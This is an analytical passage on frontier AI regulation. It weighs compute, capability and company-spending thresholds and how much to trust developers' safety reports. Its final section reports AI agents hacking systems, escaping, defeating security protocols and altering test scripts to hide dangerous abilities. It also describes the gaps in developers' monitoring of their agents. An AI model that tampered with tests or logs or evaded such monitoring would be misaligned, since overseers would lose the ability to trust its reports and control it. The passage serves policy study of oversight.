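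SB 53 probably still covers Anthropic, because a developer needs only one model above the threshold, and "most" doesn't rule out that the company's largest models exceed it. But the duty to publish a summary of risk assessments applies separately to each new frontier model, so Anthropic wouldn't have to publish one for a model below the threshold, however capable it was. The EU's lower threshold would cover more of these models, though McCandlish didn't say how many.

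McCandlish also said that relying on the compute threshold had left the hack of Hugging Face outside the rules. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the hack by OpenAI's agents didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. But the act's narrow definition of a critical safety incident might have excluded the hack whatever the model's size.

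Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the compute threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ operations. It expects this to affect its own models more than most competitors', because it thinks it trains more efficiently. The change might not help for long. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched with about 10²⁵ in two years.

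A lower threshold may also catch the wrong companies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes the technology investor David Sacks objecting that a draft federal bill with a 10²⁵ threshold would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". At the chip speed assumed earlier, 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million chip-hours. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, a start-up could cross the threshold for about $14 million. Adding a revenue threshold would exempt most start-ups, possibly including a dangerous one. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product.

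Governments could update the threshold as methods change. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the European Commission can amend the EU's thresholds itself, while SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment.

Developers also report their own training compute, and updating the threshold can't fix that. AI companies usually keep this figure secret, and McCandlish said outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's. Even a rule that doesn't consider developers' honesty can therefore depend on it. An honest firm might report 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations and accept the duties, while an evasive firm with an identical model might report 9 × 10²⁵ and avoid them.

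Even honest firms may count training compute differently. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether the total should include the compute used to generate training data, or to repeat work after a run fails. Suppose a final run took 8 × 10²⁵ operations, generating its data took 1.5 × 10²⁵ and a failed attempt took 10²⁵. The total is below 10²⁶ if only the final run counts, and just above it if all three do.

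### Measuring ability directly

A law could set its threshold by a model's abilities instead of its training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring new duties.

The results also depend on how the tester runs the test. The UK's AI Security Institute found that capping the compute an AI agent may use during a test changes its measured ability and how fast frontier capabilities seem to improve (AISI's *More compute, more capability*). An evasive developer could therefore choose a low cap and get a reassuring score without falsifying anything. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

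In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing limits on it. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so a developer could make a model much more dangerous at that stage without changing its loss.

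Ability tests are still useful because they establish a minimum for what a model can do. If a model completes an attack on a simulated network, it has that ability, whatever its developer reports. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, especially if the developer ran the test.

### Regulating the whole company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a third approach, in which the law covers large AI companies instead of particular models. Their sample rule applies to any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to this year. They expect the list of such companies to change more slowly than the technology, so generalist legislators could keep track of it. The high threshold would also exempt small firms.

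They argue that many risks don't come from any single model. A company might let a rival government steal a secret training method, or quietly abolish the committee that reviews its safety decisions. It might have a powerful agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model with that knowledge, and the two could be dangerous together. A company-wide rule could also require regular reports on newly discovered abilities, so nobody would have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one.

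A company could try to avoid the rule by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat linked companies as one, and that so few firms are at the frontier that such splitting would be obvious. They take more seriously the objection that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a rule for the biggest companies would miss many of those models. They say they have no very good answer to it.

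Some existing rules and proposals are similar. SB 53 combines a threshold for models with one for companies. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that uses spending instead of compute, covering companies that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. Lawfare outlines a self-regulatory body whose rules would bind every frontier developer. California may go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies must follow, with mandatory independent testing.

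None of these rules grades developers by honesty, but Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what covered companies should have to do, which could range from publishing reports to constant inspection like that of nuclear plants. An overseer could use spending to decide which developers to cover and adversary class to decide how to check them. It would need authority over the whole company anyway, since it can't look for undisclosed models if it has authority only over the declared ones. Spending is a poor guide to a secret state project, though, because the government may hide the budget.

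### Combining the class with the stakes

The grid below illustrates one untested way to consider the developer and the model together. Stakes are low if a false safety claim could cause only damage that a court could compensate, and high if it could contribute to mass deaths or to people losing control of an AI system. Each cell gives the least evidence that might justify confidence in the developer's claims.

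| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Negligent firm** | A signed record of the tests, and a small random sample re-run by the overseer | An AAL-2 audit, with the deciding test repeated and a check that customers get the tested model |
| **Evasive firm** | Tests through anonymous accounts, and suppliers' records that don't pass through the firm | Outside tests in a secure enclave, full compute accounting, original messages, unannounced visits and rewards for whistleblowers |
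| **State-backed developer** | The overseer's own tests of the published model, which support claims about that model only | Inspectors in data centres, chip counts, monitoring hardware that both sides trust, and intelligence (not yet achievable in full) |

The overseer has to verify the stakes as well as the adversary class. An evasive firm has an incentive to claim that its models are harmless, so the overseer should test their abilities itself before accepting the lighter checks. The stakes can also rise as soon as a developer finishes a new model, even if the company itself hasn't changed.

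Evidence good enough for one row may not be good enough for the next. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers who think Anthropic is honest can rely on the fact that METR saw that evidence. Readers who suspect evasion would also want to know who chose what METR saw.

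Compute accounting shows how much oversight the evasive, high-stakes cell requires. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a system for tracking how AI companies divide their computing power between research and other work. They think extra safeguards could limit its error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. For a company with 500,000 chips running at the speed assumed earlier, 6% of the computing done in a 90-day quarter is about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. A single hidden training run of that size could be as large as the runs behind many of Anthropic's 2026 models. The overseer would still need whistleblowers and internal messages to find it.

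Suppliers' records would be easier to get if the law required suppliers to keep them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have imposed duties on companies that provide computing power. SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose duties only on developers.

### When a developer's own AI misleads it

A company's staff may honestly send the overseer a false report because their own AI agents misled them. OpenAI's 2026 disclosures, including the Medicare and Hugging Face hacks, show that agents can do things their developer never intended. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes AI agents, sometimes working together, defeating AI companies' security protocols.

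An agent that escapes is mainly a safety problem, but it also becomes an oversight problem if agents write the tests, keep the logs or summarise the results. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* reports on a study of leading developers' public descriptions of their controls, by researchers at Oxford University and SaferAI. OpenAI says another model reviews about 99.9% of its agents' internal coding work, but the review arrives about 30 minutes later. At Anthropic, people read roughly thirty summaries a week. Human reviewers also see the agent's own explanation of its code, which makes them more likely to accept the code. Over time, an agent's blind spots can end up in the tests meant to catch them.

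Suppose an agent alters a test script to hide a dangerous ability, and the developer signs the report in good faith. A routine sample would probably miss that one change, and even if the overseer picked the right test, rerunning the altered script would give the same false result.

AI agents don't fit any of the three classes. A court can't usefully fine or question an agent, which makes it a little like a state-backed developer. But unlike with a human witness, the overseer can copy the agent, run it thousands of times in slightly different situations and switch it off.

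A fourth class for AI systems would still be a mistake, because someone has to answer for a false report and agents are hard to hold responsible. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* warns that agents will merge, split and dissolve so quickly that people they harm may not know which one was responsible. A separate class would also let managers who had ordered a falsification blame the software.

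A better approach is to keep three classes for developers and check whether the developer's AI agents could have altered each piece of evidence. If they could have, the overseer should check that evidence as if it came from an evasive firm, even if the overseer trusts the developer's staff. These checks should be easier than at an evasive firm, because an honest developer also wants to know whether its agents are misleading it. The developer can store logs where agents can't change them, have people write the scripts for the most important tests, and plant a few altered records to test whether its monitoring detects them. Protected logs would also help expose a manager who falsely blamed an agent.

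Outside evaluators also need evidence the agents can't tamper with. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to let several organisations place evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. These evaluators could discover that managers had misreported the teams' findings, but an agent that altered the logs could mislead both the evaluators and the internal teams.

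A model's capabilities matter to an overseer because a more capable model can do more harm and, if its developer uses it as an agent, may also make the developer's own records less reliable. An honest company whose agents write its code and run its safety tests may need some of the checks designed for dishonest companies, which it might not need if people did that work.
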